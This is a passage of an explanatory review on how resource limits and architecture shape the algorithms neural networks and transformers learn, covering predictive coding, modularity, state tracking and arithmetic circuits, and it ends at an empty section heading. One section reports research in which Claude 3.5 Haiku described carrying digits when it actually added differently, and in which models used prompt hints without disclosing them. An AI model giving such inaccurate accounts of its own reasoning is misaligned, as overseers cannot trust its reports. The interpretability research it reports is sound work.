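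These pressures can shape what a model learns only if they act during training. If an operator cuts off a trained model after 1,000 tokens, its answers may get worse, but its weights stay the same. But if training rewards correct answers and gives a small penalty for each token, the model can learn a shorter method. It might also learn to do more of the work inside each forward pass, so shorter text doesn't always mean less computation.

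People and models also differ in how much text they can hold at once. People lose the exact wording of a sentence after a few words, whereas some current models can read a million tokens. Both might benefit from summaries, but a person would need to start summarising much sooner.

Griffiths suggests that the closest match to the human situation would be a machine that faced all the limits at once, such as a space probe. A probe has little power, must act on its own, and can exchange messages with Earth only slowly. Most AI systems run in data centres, where developers can relax one limit by paying for more chips or collecting more data.

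### Energy penalties and prediction

The best-known experiments on energy concern predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, suppresses the signals it expected and concentrates on the errors. Most computer models of predictive coding are designed to work this way. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali and colleagues asked whether predictive coding would develop by itself in networks that had to save energy.

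They showed recurrent networks sequences of ten handwritten digits in numerical order, starting at a random digit and going from nine back to zero. Each network had 784 units, one for every pixel. Learning could change only the connections between the units, so a network couldn't save energy by ignoring the images. The total input to the units at time t was

aₜ = Whₜ₋₁ + xₜ

where xₜ is the image, hₜ₋₁ is the units' previous output, and W is the matrix of learned connections. Training minimised the average size of aₜ. The researchers used this as a stand-in for the energy that goes into firing and into transmitting signals across synapses.

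The networks learned to inhibit the pixels of the digit that was about to appear, and the inhibition became more accurate as the sequence went on. On average, about 17 units in each network behaved as predictors, while about 550 responded differently when an unexpected digit interrupted the sequence. When the researchers silenced the predictors, the networks could no longer use the earlier digits to improve their predictions. Silencing the same number of other units had little effect.

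The strategy a network learned depended on how the researchers defined the penalty. Networks trained only to keep their outputs low did so with strong, unspecific inhibition, which increased the energy their synapses used. Adding a penalty on the weights made their total energy use competitive with that of the predictive networks, but the inhibition was still broad. Two networks could therefore use similar amounts of energy but have different strategies.

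The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the easiest way to make aₜ small is for the recurrent signal Whₜ₋₁ to equal −xₜ, which means predicting the next image and cancelling it. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that saving energy and predicting the input differ little or not at all in this setting. The division between predictors and error units, which they didn't build in, is the more interesting finding.

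*Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* (Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann, 2025) tested a harder version with natural photographs. People move their eyes about three times a second, and the image on the retina jumps each time, but the world seems to stay still. The researchers showed a network a series of partial views of each photograph, following simulated human eye movements. The network received the direction and distance of each movement beforehand. As before, training minimised the total input to the units.

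The network learned to inhibit the view it was about to receive. To do this, it tracked its gaze position within the whole photograph, although it received only the relative movements. A linear readout of its units explained over 90% of the variation in that position. Silencing the 22 of its 4,096 hidden units that contributed most to the readout left the network inhibiting the current view instead of the next one. Silencing 22 random units made no notable difference.

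The same kind of network didn't develop this map when the researchers trained it to recognise objects or to give similar internal responses to nearby views of a scene. This is a useful control because only the objective changed. But neither of the other objectives required the network to predict its next view. A network trained to predict the view with no reference to energy might well have developed the same map.

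In both experiments, the networks' only task was to save energy. *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* (Zhang, Chitic and Bohté, 2025) added an energy penalty to a network that also had to classify handwritten digits. The network's artificial neurons communicated in brief spikes, as real neurons do. Each neuron had one compartment for signals from the layer below and another for feedback from the layer above, and the penalty was the average difference in voltage between the two compartments.

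The penalised networks produced fewer spikes and had smaller weights, but their error rate rose from 1.83% to 2.41%. They could also recreate the internal activity associated with an expected digit from the feedback signal alone, without an image. A control network with no penalty could not do this, even when the researchers used a version from earlier in training that matched the penalised network's accuracy. The difference is therefore unlikely to be merely a result of the penalised network's lower accuracy.

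Prediction was partly built in here too, because the penalty is lower when feedback and incoming signals agree. Zhang and colleagues also compared only one randomly chosen network of each kind in the detailed tests. The three studies are good evidence that penalising activity can reorganise a network's internal processing, but they don't show how much of the brain's predictive processing comes from a shortage of energy.

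### Wiring costs and modules

Neuroscientists have long suspected that the need to save wiring also makes brains modular, with densely connected groups of neurons and few links between the groups. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested this by evolving small networks on a computer.

The networks had eight inputs, forming a tiny retina with left and right halves. They had to report whether both halves contained an object, defined as any of certain pixel patterns. In one condition, evolution selected networks only for correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with less wiring, measured as the sum of squared connection lengths, though this second goal affected selection only a quarter of the time. The researchers ran each condition 50 times, for 25,000 generations each.

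| | Selected for performance | Selected for performance and low wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Units that perfectly answer the left and right questions separately | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Median proportion of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

Q measures how many more connections fall within groups than expected by chance. The third row is the strongest evidence about strategy because it concerns what individual units compute. Many networks penalized for wiring computed an answer for each side and then combined the two. This is a simple form of breaking a problem into parts. Griffiths attributed that strategy to limited computation, but here the limit was on wiring.

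Clune and colleagues then searched for the best network at every combination of wiring cost and modularity. They found perfect networks with almost any degree of modularity, so selection for correct answers alone did not particularly favor modular ones. But the perfect networks with the least wiring were all highly modular, so selection for low wiring cost favored modular networks among those that were equally good at the task.

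Some simpler explanations for the modularity don't work. Scattering the inputs at random still gave a modularity score of 0.35, so the networks weren't modular merely because the left inputs were close together. Basing the wiring cost on the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results, but adding an unrelated second goal did not. A wiring cost also made the networks more modular on a task that didn't divide into parts, though less so than on the original task.

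The modular networks also adapted faster. When the task changed from detecting objects on both sides to detecting one on either side, they typically needed 3 generations to perform perfectly again, compared with 65 for the others. For the reverse change, they needed 12 generations instead of about 220. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) extends the result to modules inside larger modules. Its simulated networks didn't become hierarchical without a connection cost, even when the task was hierarchical.

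Modularity can also arise without a penalty on wiring. Earlier experiments produced it by repeatedly switching between tasks that had parts in common, and at its strongest this method worked about as well as penalizing wiring. Finding modules in a language model would therefore be weak evidence about the chip it ran on.

In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, Achterberg and colleagues used gradient descent to train networks on a simple inference task. They gave each unit a position in three-dimensional space and penalized communication between distant units during training. The networks became modular, with only a few steps between any two units, and units with similar functions ended up close together. Single units still responded to mixtures of several variables. A researcher could therefore find distinct modules in such a network's wiring without finding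 a single function for each unit.

Later work tested whether the layout had to match the brain. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes networks whose units stand for brain regions. Only the networks with a spatial layout could predict people's brain activity, and only when the regions were in their true positions. The influence of geometry appeared early in training, then weakened as the networks learned the task. Since networks can match brain activity without using the brain's algorithm, these results are better evidence about how the networks are organised than about which strategies they learn.

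A limited number of connections doesn't determine what a network learns to represent, either. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) compares learning rules on tasks that combine sound and video, with equally sparse connections in the main comparisons. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, kept less information about the input for each unit of useful information than backpropagation did. But backpropagation in a shallow network came close to the Hebbian result when weights couldn't be negative, so that restriction, rather than the learning rule, may explain some of the difference.

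All these networks were tiny by current standards, and in each case the researchers chose the constraint. Within those limits, the wiring experiments are the clearest evidence that scarcity can change a network's algorithm, because Clune and colleagues showed both that a solution with more wiring worked and that networks penalized for wiring avoided it. A GPU imposes no such penalty on a language model, since the training objective doesn't account for distance between units in the same layer.

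### Fading memory

Memory limits allow a more direct comparison with people, because reading times can be measured. People slow down at unexpected words, so researchers can compare their reading times with a language model's surprisal at each word, the same −log p used as the error in training.

In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022), Kuribayashi and colleagues limited how many earlier words a model could use. Surprisal matched human reading better when the model had less context. This fits the idea that people have trouble holding on to earlier words and rely mostly on recent ones.

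A model that also learned with a human-like memory might do even better. In the 1990s, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman found that small recurrent networks learned an artificial grammar better when their memory started out limited. The usual explanation is that forgetting makes a learner focus on nearby words, and may force it to find more abstract patterns because it can't keep the exact words.

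Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested this in transformers with 13.7 million parameters. They trained them on 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years, and later on 100 million. After the model had calculated how much attention to pay to an earlier token, they multiplied the result by a retention factor B, which depends on the token's distance d:

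B(d) = 1 when d < E

B(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1) ÷ (n − E))^(1/(eα)) when d ≥ E

E is the length of a short buffer in which memory is perfect, n is the number of tokens the model can read, e is about 2.718, and α controls how fast memory fades. With E = 10, n = 256 and α = 2, the model would keep 64% of its attention to the first token beyond the buffer and 17% to a token 100 places back.

Immediate forgetting made the models slightly worse at predicting text. They misspelled many words because they had trouble connecting even the pieces of a single word. Thamma and Heilbron then added the buffer, which keeps the last 5 to 10 tokens, or about three to seven words. People have a similar brief memory for what they just heard.

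The table compares models that had a buffer of 10 tokens with models that had perfect memory. The researchers trained ten pairs of models, and both models in each pair had the same starting weights and saw the text in the same order.

| Change with fading memory | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting text (lower is better) | −0.0135 | −0.0207 |
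| Accuracy on a grammar test | +1.0 points | +2.3 points |
| Fit to button-press reading times (higher is better) | −176 | −98 |
| Fit to eye-tracking times (higher is better) | −17 | −18 |

The models with fading memory learned language slightly better but predicted human reading worse. The improvement in their prediction error on text was no larger than the usual difference between two training runs, but it was consistent across the pairs. The gains in grammar came mainly from patterns between fairly close words, such as agreement between a subject and its verb. With trillions of tokens, a model could probably learn from the text alone that nearby words matter most, and the advantage of fading memory would shrink.

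Better models sometimes fit reading times worse, and two common explanations don't account for it here. One is that models are trained on far more language than any person encounters, but these were trained on about as much as a child hears. The other is that strong models memorise rare words, so they predict them too easily and underestimate how long people take to read them. The fit did worsen mainly on rare words, but the models didn't consistently underestimate those reading times.

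Other experiments with a bias toward recent words had the opposite result. In a 2024 study, adding such a bias to an already trained model improved the fit, but the researchers had tuned the bias's strength to match reading times. In a 2025 study, using the same bias during training brought no improvement, though a different bias did help. That bias varied between attention heads and usually reached back much further than human working memory. So even the direction of the effect depends on when the limit applies and what form it takes.

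Reading times may also be a poor guide to how people understand language. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the models that best predict reading times behave like simple statistics over short runs of words. Much of what surprisal explains about reading times seems to come from how common each word is. Cutting a model's context makes it behave more like those simple statistics, so the improvement that Kuribayashi and colleagues found might have more to do with how people's eyes move than with how they follow an argument.

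A memory that fades uniformly only roughly imitates human forgetting. People can remember an important name from several sentences back and forget an ordinary word from the last one. Thamma and Heilbron cite a 2022 model with limited memory that retained words selectively. It predicted reading times better than a model with perfect memory, especially for sentences with nested clauses.

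## The parallel strategies that transformers learn

Researchers had to add wiring penalties and fading memory to their networks, but every transformer is already limited to a few dozen layers, each of which processes thousands of tokens in parallel. This design suits algorithms that can do most of their work at once better than those in which every step needs the result of the previous one.

Take a game in which someone hides a ball under one of three cups and then shuffles the cups eight times. Each shuffle is a permutation, a rearrangement of the same objects. Combining all eight in order takes seven steps: the first shuffle with the second, the result with the third, and so on. But one can also combine neighbours in pairs:

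- Round 1: shuffles 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8
- Round 2: shuffles 1–4 and 5–8
- Round 3: shuffles 1–8

This still takes seven combinations, but only three rounds, because the combinations within a round don't depend on each other. Combining n shuffles one at a time takes n − 1 steps, while combining them in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. A hundred shuffles take 99 steps or 7 rounds, and a million take 20 rounds.

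Pairing works because the grouping doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same. Suppose one shuffle swaps the left and middle cups and the next swaps the middle and right cups. Together they send the left cup to the far right and move the other two one place to the left, wherever the ball is. Halfway through, a person following the cups knows where the ball is after four shuffles, while the pairing method has computed what shuffles 5 to 8 would do to any starting arrangement.

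Pairing can involve extra work. If the task is to give the arrangement after every shuffle, not just the last, going in order still takes seven combinations, while a version of pairing that finishes in three rounds takes 17. The extra work is often worthwhile on a chip that can do many combinations at once.

### Circuit depth and the parallelism tradeoff

Complexity theorists measure this kind of serial work with circuits. A circuit is a diagram of simple operations joined by wires, and its depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. A function's circuit depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that circuit depth doesn't depend on how someone programs the function. It also corresponds to the time the calculation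 would take with a separate processor for every operation. They count only circuits of moderate size, since a huge lookup table could otherwise replace a long calculation.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass. The proof assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the text gets longer, and that the precision of the numbers inside the network, measured in bits, grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens. That is enough precision to record a position in the text but not to pack the whole text into one vector.

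Their circuits use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and check whether at least k of them are on. Under these assumptions, a circuit of the following depth can reproduce a transformer with d layers:

3 + (9 + 2s)d

Here s is the depth needed to add many numbers approximately. The formula doesn't include the length of the text, so the depth stays the same however long the text is. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such fixed-depth circuits can solve with a moderate number of gates.

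If TC⁰ is as limited as complexity theorists generally assume, no transformer of this kind can exactly solve every case of some familiar problems, including systems of linear equations and many planning problems. On a similar assumption, combining shuffles of five or more objects is also too hard, though combining shuffles of three is not.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff. The parallelism that lets developers train on enormous amounts of text would also keep the computation in each pass shallow. They add that the limit might help learning by ruling out unhelpful solutions, but say they have no evidence for this.

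The theorem concerns inputs that grow without bound, so it may not matter for inputs of ordinary size. If each layer could do one round of pairing, 20 layers would be enough for a million shuffles of five objects. The proof also covers only a single pass, so it doesn't apply to a model that writes out intermediate results and reads them back. Many shallow methods fit within the limit, so researchers have had to train transformers and look inside them to find out which methods they learn.

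### Shortcuts through step-by-step machines

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained transformers to imitate finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed list of possible states and moves from one to another as it reads its inputs:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here qₜ is the state after input t, σₜ is that input, and δ is the machine's rule. The parity task that Danieli and colleagues used is an example, with one state for odd and another for even. A recurrent network can follow such a rule directly. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of inputs.

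"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proved that a transformer can use pairing as a shortcut for any finite-state machine. Many machines have shortcuts that need even fewer layers. Suppose a robot moves left and right along a corridor and stays put when it hits a wall. A transformer can track the robot with two layers, however long the corridor, by finding the last time it was at a wall and adding up its moves since then.

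In the experiments, GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers learned 19 machines from sequences of 100 inputs. They were trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so memorising the answers would not have worked. With enough layers, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on every machine. A 16-layer network that updated the state once per layer would process only 16 of the 100 inputs, so the successful networks must have learned some shortcut.

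It is less clear which shortcuts they learned. Some attention heads spread their attention evenly over all the earlier inputs, as they would if the network were counting them, and others picked out the robot's last contact with a wall. Liu and colleagues did not work out the full algorithm for most machines. Training was also unstable, and many runs did much worse than the best one.

The shortcuts were also fragile. A transformer can find parity by counting the ones and then checking whether the count is odd, but the second step may work only for counts that appeared in training. About half the training inputs were ones, so a sequence of 100 inputs nearly always contained between 35 and 65 ones. The transformer's accuracy fell when the researchers changed that proportion, and it dropped sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, remained perfectly accurate in both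 tests because it doesn't need to keep a count.

This comparison is good evidence that architecture affects strategy, since both kinds of network learned the same task. But transformers can also learn the step-by-step method. They did so, and stayed accurate on longer sequences, when the researchers trained them to write out each state and gave them a bias toward recent tokens. A shortcut may also be hard to learn even when it exists. Liu and colleagues say that one suitable transformer layer can compute parity, but the single-layer transformer that Danieli and colleagues trained did little better than chance.

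### Two ways to track a shuffle

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for pairing inside trained language models. They generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles of either three or five objects, and kept a tenth for analysis. Models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families had to give the arrangement after every shuffle. Most experiments used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The task is a useful test case because one can rewrite many other problems, including the simulation of any finite-state machine, as shuffles of five objects.

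The researchers considered four possible methods. One uses the fact that every shuffle amounts to either an odd or an even number of swaps. A model can find the parity of the whole sequence by counting the odd shuffles, without following any of the objects. For five objects, knowing the parity rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements.

| Method | Successive rounds for 100 shuffles | Evidence in trained models |
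|---|---|---|
| Follow the shuffles one at a time | About 100 | None |
| Finish in a fixed number of rounds (possible for three objects) | The same for any length | None |
| Combine neighbouring stretches in pairs | About 7 | Yes |
| Find the parity first, then use pairing for the rest | A few for parity, then about 7 | Yes |

To tell these methods apart, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in a sequence so that the model gave a different final answer. They then replaced one layer's internal values for the beginning of the sequence with those from the original run, and checked whether the original answer returned. If a model uses pairing, information about the first shuffle moves further along the sequence in each layer, so later layers require a longer replacement. The required length grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected with pairing. Small classifiers used to identify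 the arrangement from the model's internal values also improved roughly exponentially with depth.

In other models, the parity was readable from early layers, and some attention heads focused on the odd shuffles. These models learned the parity first and then the full arrangement. Both kinds of model were accurate on sequences up to about the length they had trained on and much less accurate on longer ones. The parity-first models usually began to fail at shorter lengths, although they kept getting the parity right at somewhat longer lengths than the arrangement.

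Which method a model learned depended heavily on its training. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn plain pairing if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the parity method if they had not. Sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed the method. The researchers could also choose the method in advance by first training a model to predict parity or training it on artificial documents with topics. Training on the artificial documents always led to plain pairing.

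These models could have used two different algorithms to give the same answers on the same chip. They had too few layers to follow 100 shuffles one at a time, but that limit didn't determine which of the other methods they learned. Li and colleagues also caution that their tests can rule out a method but can't prove that a model uses exactly the method that fits the results.

Language models may rarely need either method for ordinary text. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tracking problems that only set something to a new value as easier than those in which everything can interact. If a story says that Anna put the keys in a drawer, a reader can forget where they were before. If two objects swap places, each one's new position depends on the old ones, so every earlier swap matters.

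### Searching a graph from every point at once

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) reports a similar doubling in networks that search. The network received a list of one-way links between points, in random order, along with a start and a goal, and had to output the next point on a path to the goal. Finding the next step in a simple logical proof has the same form.

The trained transformers, which had six layers with one attention head each, searched from every point at once, whereas a person might follow one path, reach a dead end and go back. For each point, they stored a set of other points reachable from it. If point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, a transformer can merge the sets for points 1 and 3 and record that point 5 is reachable from point 1. Since each layer can merge sets that earlier layers have already enlarged, the distance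 searched can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

The evidence for this is fairly direct. The researchers changed individual attention weights to find the ones that affected the answer, then changed parts of the input to find what information those weights depended on. They analysed 2,000 inputs for each network and could trace an unbroken chain of merges for almost every input in the well-trained networks, but not in an untrained one.

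The networks learned this method only from suitable data. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on them was unreliable on longer searches. A network trained on an even mix of distances was almost perfect. When the researchers limited training to searches of 12 steps or fewer, the network could handle searches of 13 and 14 steps but none longer. It often merged smaller sets than it could have, probably because it had more layers than it needed and so could solve the training searches without using them efficiently.

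Larger graphs were also harder to learn. The proportion of eight-layer networks' training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, and bigger networks did not reliably need less training. Letting the networks search one step at a time reduced the number of layers they needed, but larger graphs were still hard to learn. All the networks were tiny, so the results don't set a limit on current language models.

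Theory gives some reason to expect transformers to learn the parallel method. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) proves that a transformer can perform such searches if its depth grows with the logarithm of the graph's size, while a single-layer transformer would need a width that grows nearly in proportion to the graph. Transformers can also combine parallel and serial search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyses a transformer that moves through a graph one point at a time. At each step, it calculates in parallel which unvisited neighbours are within a certain distance of the goal.

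### How language models add

Adding on paper is also serial, because each column may need a carry from the column to its right. Fast adding circuits avoid waiting for each carry in turn by using something like pairing. They work out in parallel which stretches of columns would pass a carry along.

In 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published a study of how one of the company's language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 in a single pass. The researchers traced how the model's features, which are internal patterns that respond to something recognisable, affected each other.

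They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum: features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit exactly: a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The estimate can be rough. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than five away from the true sum identifies the right one. The carry never appears as a separate step, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes it.

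The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model had to predict the year, 1995, in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is strong evidence that the feature helps determine the last digit.

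*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the same kind of sum geometrically. It studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. These models represent a number partly as a position along a line and partly as angles on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units.

On the circle that repeats every 10 units, each unit is 36 degrees. After removing full turns, the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives

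216° + 324° = 540°, which is the same position as 180°.

That is five units around the circle, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 units, the same addition gives 342 degrees, which is the position of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm because adding numbers this way is like turning the hand of a clock. The name comes from earlier work on small networks.

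In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes for the two numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the code for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test the geometry, the researchers replaced a number's internal vector with a simplified version that contained only the line and the four circles. At its best layer, this did about 86% as much to restore the right answer as the original vector did. They couldn't find the exact operation that adds the angles, though they suspect the network uses trigonometric identities such as

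cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) had also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but reached a different conclusion. It argued that the models have no general algorithm for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce correct answers. For 226 − 68, one of these neurons raises the probability of every answer between 150 and 180. Other neurons do the same for other groups of numbers, and their combined effect makes 158 the most likely answer. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a simple rule of this kind.

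The two accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like a narrow rule by itself, but it may be responding to a position on the circle that repeats every 10 units. The accounts still differ on whether a general rule produces the position for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark could model the important neurons' inputs well enough to keep about 75% of their performance, so other methods may also contribute. They acknowledge that the Clock algorithm may be one of several that a model uses together.

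Two studies have found similar parts in Llama 3.1 8B. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies individual neurons that track a sum's last digit, its tens digit and whether it is odd or even. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition even for things that repeat in cycles, such as months, where one might have expected a cycle of 12. The paper traces part of the calculation to 28 neurons in one layer. Changing the model's answers took a very strong intervention, so other parts of the network probably contribute. Frontier models are far larger and may add differently.

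### Why the models don't carry

The parallel architecture can't fully explain why a model adds 36 and 59 without carrying. The schoolbook method needs only a few successive steps for two-digit numbers, and even GPT-J has 28 layers. With the 100 shuffles, by contrast, a small model has too few layers to go one step at a time.

Parallelism could still have an indirect effect. A person would have to apply fifty rules of thumb one after another, but all of a transformer's neurons run on every pass. It can estimate the size and look up the last digit in the time it would take to do either one. A wide network can therefore use many partial methods without taking longer.

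Training data probably matters more than hardware. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to multiply four-digit numbers from examples that had a space before each digit of the answer. The network used the position of each space to store the carry for the next digit. A transformer can therefore learn to carry if the format of its examples helps. The paper suggests that large language models don't learn to carry because their training data never required them to do it systematically.

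Tokenization also affects which methods a model can use. Llama 3.1 treats every whole number up to 999 as one token, so it receives 36 as a single unit and would have to work out the digits before it could carry between columns. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into single digits and must therefore use an additional method to combine them. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the tokenizer determined whether networks trained only on addition developed circular number codes. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the codes a network learned depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

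Next-token prediction doesn't reward orderly steps either, and text often gives a sum's answer without any working. A rough estimate of the answer and a rule for its last digit each reduce the prediction error, even before the model can combine them, while a half-learned carrying procedure might not help at all. This would explain why Nikankin and colleagues found that simple rules already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic early in training, though they didn't test the explanation directly.

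Researchers comparing architectures can easily mistake one of these causes for another. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a transformer and a plain feed-forward network to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. Both memorised their training examples long before they could handle new ones. In an early comparison, this delay was more than twice as long for the transformer as for the feed-forward network. After the researchers tuned the training of each network, it was only 1.11 times as long. They measured how quickly the networks learned to generalise, not which algorithms they learned, but a difference in strategy could also come from how the networks were trained rather than from their architecture.

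Depth is therefore a good explanation for why transformers avoid long step-by-step procedures. For short problems like two-digit sums, the data, the tokenizer and the objective explain more.

### The model's account of its own method

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced how the model had produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, for rough sizes and last digits.

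The Transformer Circuits Thread study attributes the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to add because training strengthened features that helped it predict sums. It learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, which usually describe carrying. Ordinary training does not reward the model for making its explanation match its calculation.

The architecture still allows accurate reports. When the model writes its explanation, its attention layers can use information stored at earlier tokens, including some from the calculation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment on two models that had to choose between options with several attributes. Their reports of how much each attribute mattered correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74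 and 0.75 on new kinds of choices. However, these reports concern stable preferences, not the steps of one forward pass.

Other evidence is mixed. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models could sometimes name a concept that researchers had added to their internal activity. But when researchers put hints about the answer in a prompt, the models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that, during training, models learned to make decisions long before they could describe them faithfully, and that this later ability appeared suddenly.

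Even an accurate description may not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to. If Claude had used the carrying method, its explanation would have been true, but it might still have come from textbooks.

### Quick human thinking as a comparison

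It is fairer to compare a transformer's single forward pass with what a person can do at a glance than with a person's written method of addition. Brains are also massively parallel, and by the hundred-step argument they have time for only about a hundred successive steps in half a second. Using the written method for the comparison can misleadingly suggest that people add in orderly steps while machines use a jumble of shortcuts.

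A person can reject 36 + 59 = 61 at once because 61 is much too small, and can reject 36 + 59 = 94 because 6 and 9 don't add up to a number ending in 4. Neither check requires carrying. Like Claude, most adults know the sums of single digits by heart. They can't observe in detail how they recall them, and Anthropic notes that even neuroscientists don't know everything about how their own brains work. A person who says "I carried the one" after a quick mental sum may be describing what they did or repeating what they learned at school.

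The cup game is a less equal comparison because people and transformers receive the shuffles differently. A person sees one shuffle at a time and can update the ball's position while waiting for the next, so following the game in order takes no extra time. A transformer that reads a finished list of 100 shuffles receives them all together and has only a few layers to combine them. If a person had to give the ball's final position after looking at the same list for half a second, they wouldn't have time to follow the shuffles one by one either.

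## Where different systems converge and where they diverge

People and transformers have little hardware in common, so if both check a quick sum by its rough size and its last digit, hardware is unlikely to be the reason. More probably, both cues are useful to any system that has to judge a sum quickly. The main argument against hardware mattering much is that the world and the data allow only a limited number of good solutions to a hard problem, so learners that start out different should end up alike.

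Different systems could be alike in their representations (the internal patterns they use to encode their inputs), in the algorithm they run on those representations, or in the errors they make. One kind of likeness doesn't guarantee another. For example, two taxi drivers can know the same map but plan their routes differently.

There is good evidence that different networks learn similar representations, but mostly for coarse structure. Evidence that they learn the same algorithms comes from a few circuits in small networks. They share some errors but not others. Nearly all of these studies compare networks that run on the same sort of chip, so they test the effects of architecture and data but not of hardware.

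### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for convergence. It proposes that networks trained on different data, even on images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are both shadows of the same scene, and a network that learned enough from either should recover the same facts.

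Huh and colleagues expect larger models to converge more. A representation that works for many tasks has to meet more constraints than one that works for a few, so fewer representations are possible. Large networks are also more likely to be able to express the best solution, whereas two small ones may learn different imperfect solutions. And because deep networks tend to favour simple fits to the data, a large network shouldn't learn an elaborate, idiosyncratic solution just because it has spare capacity.

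For one idealised kind of learning, they derive the convergence mathematically. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Its best solution is to give each observation a vector f such that

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

The dot product on the left measures how similar the two vectors are. P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b close together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of observing each one. Things that occur together more often than chance therefore get similar vectors. If every event produced exactly one image and one caption, and no two events shared an image or caption, these probabilities would be the same for images as for captions. The two networks would then learn the same similarities, whatever machines they ran on.

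Real images and captions don't correspond so neatly. A caption can express a belief in free speech, which no photograph can, but it can't fully convey what it is like to watch a solar eclipse. The idea still works fairly well for colours. Huh and colleagues mapped which colours are similar, first using the colours that occur together in images and then using the colour words that occur together in text. The two maps were roughly the same, and they resembled human perception.

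### Measuring similarity between networks

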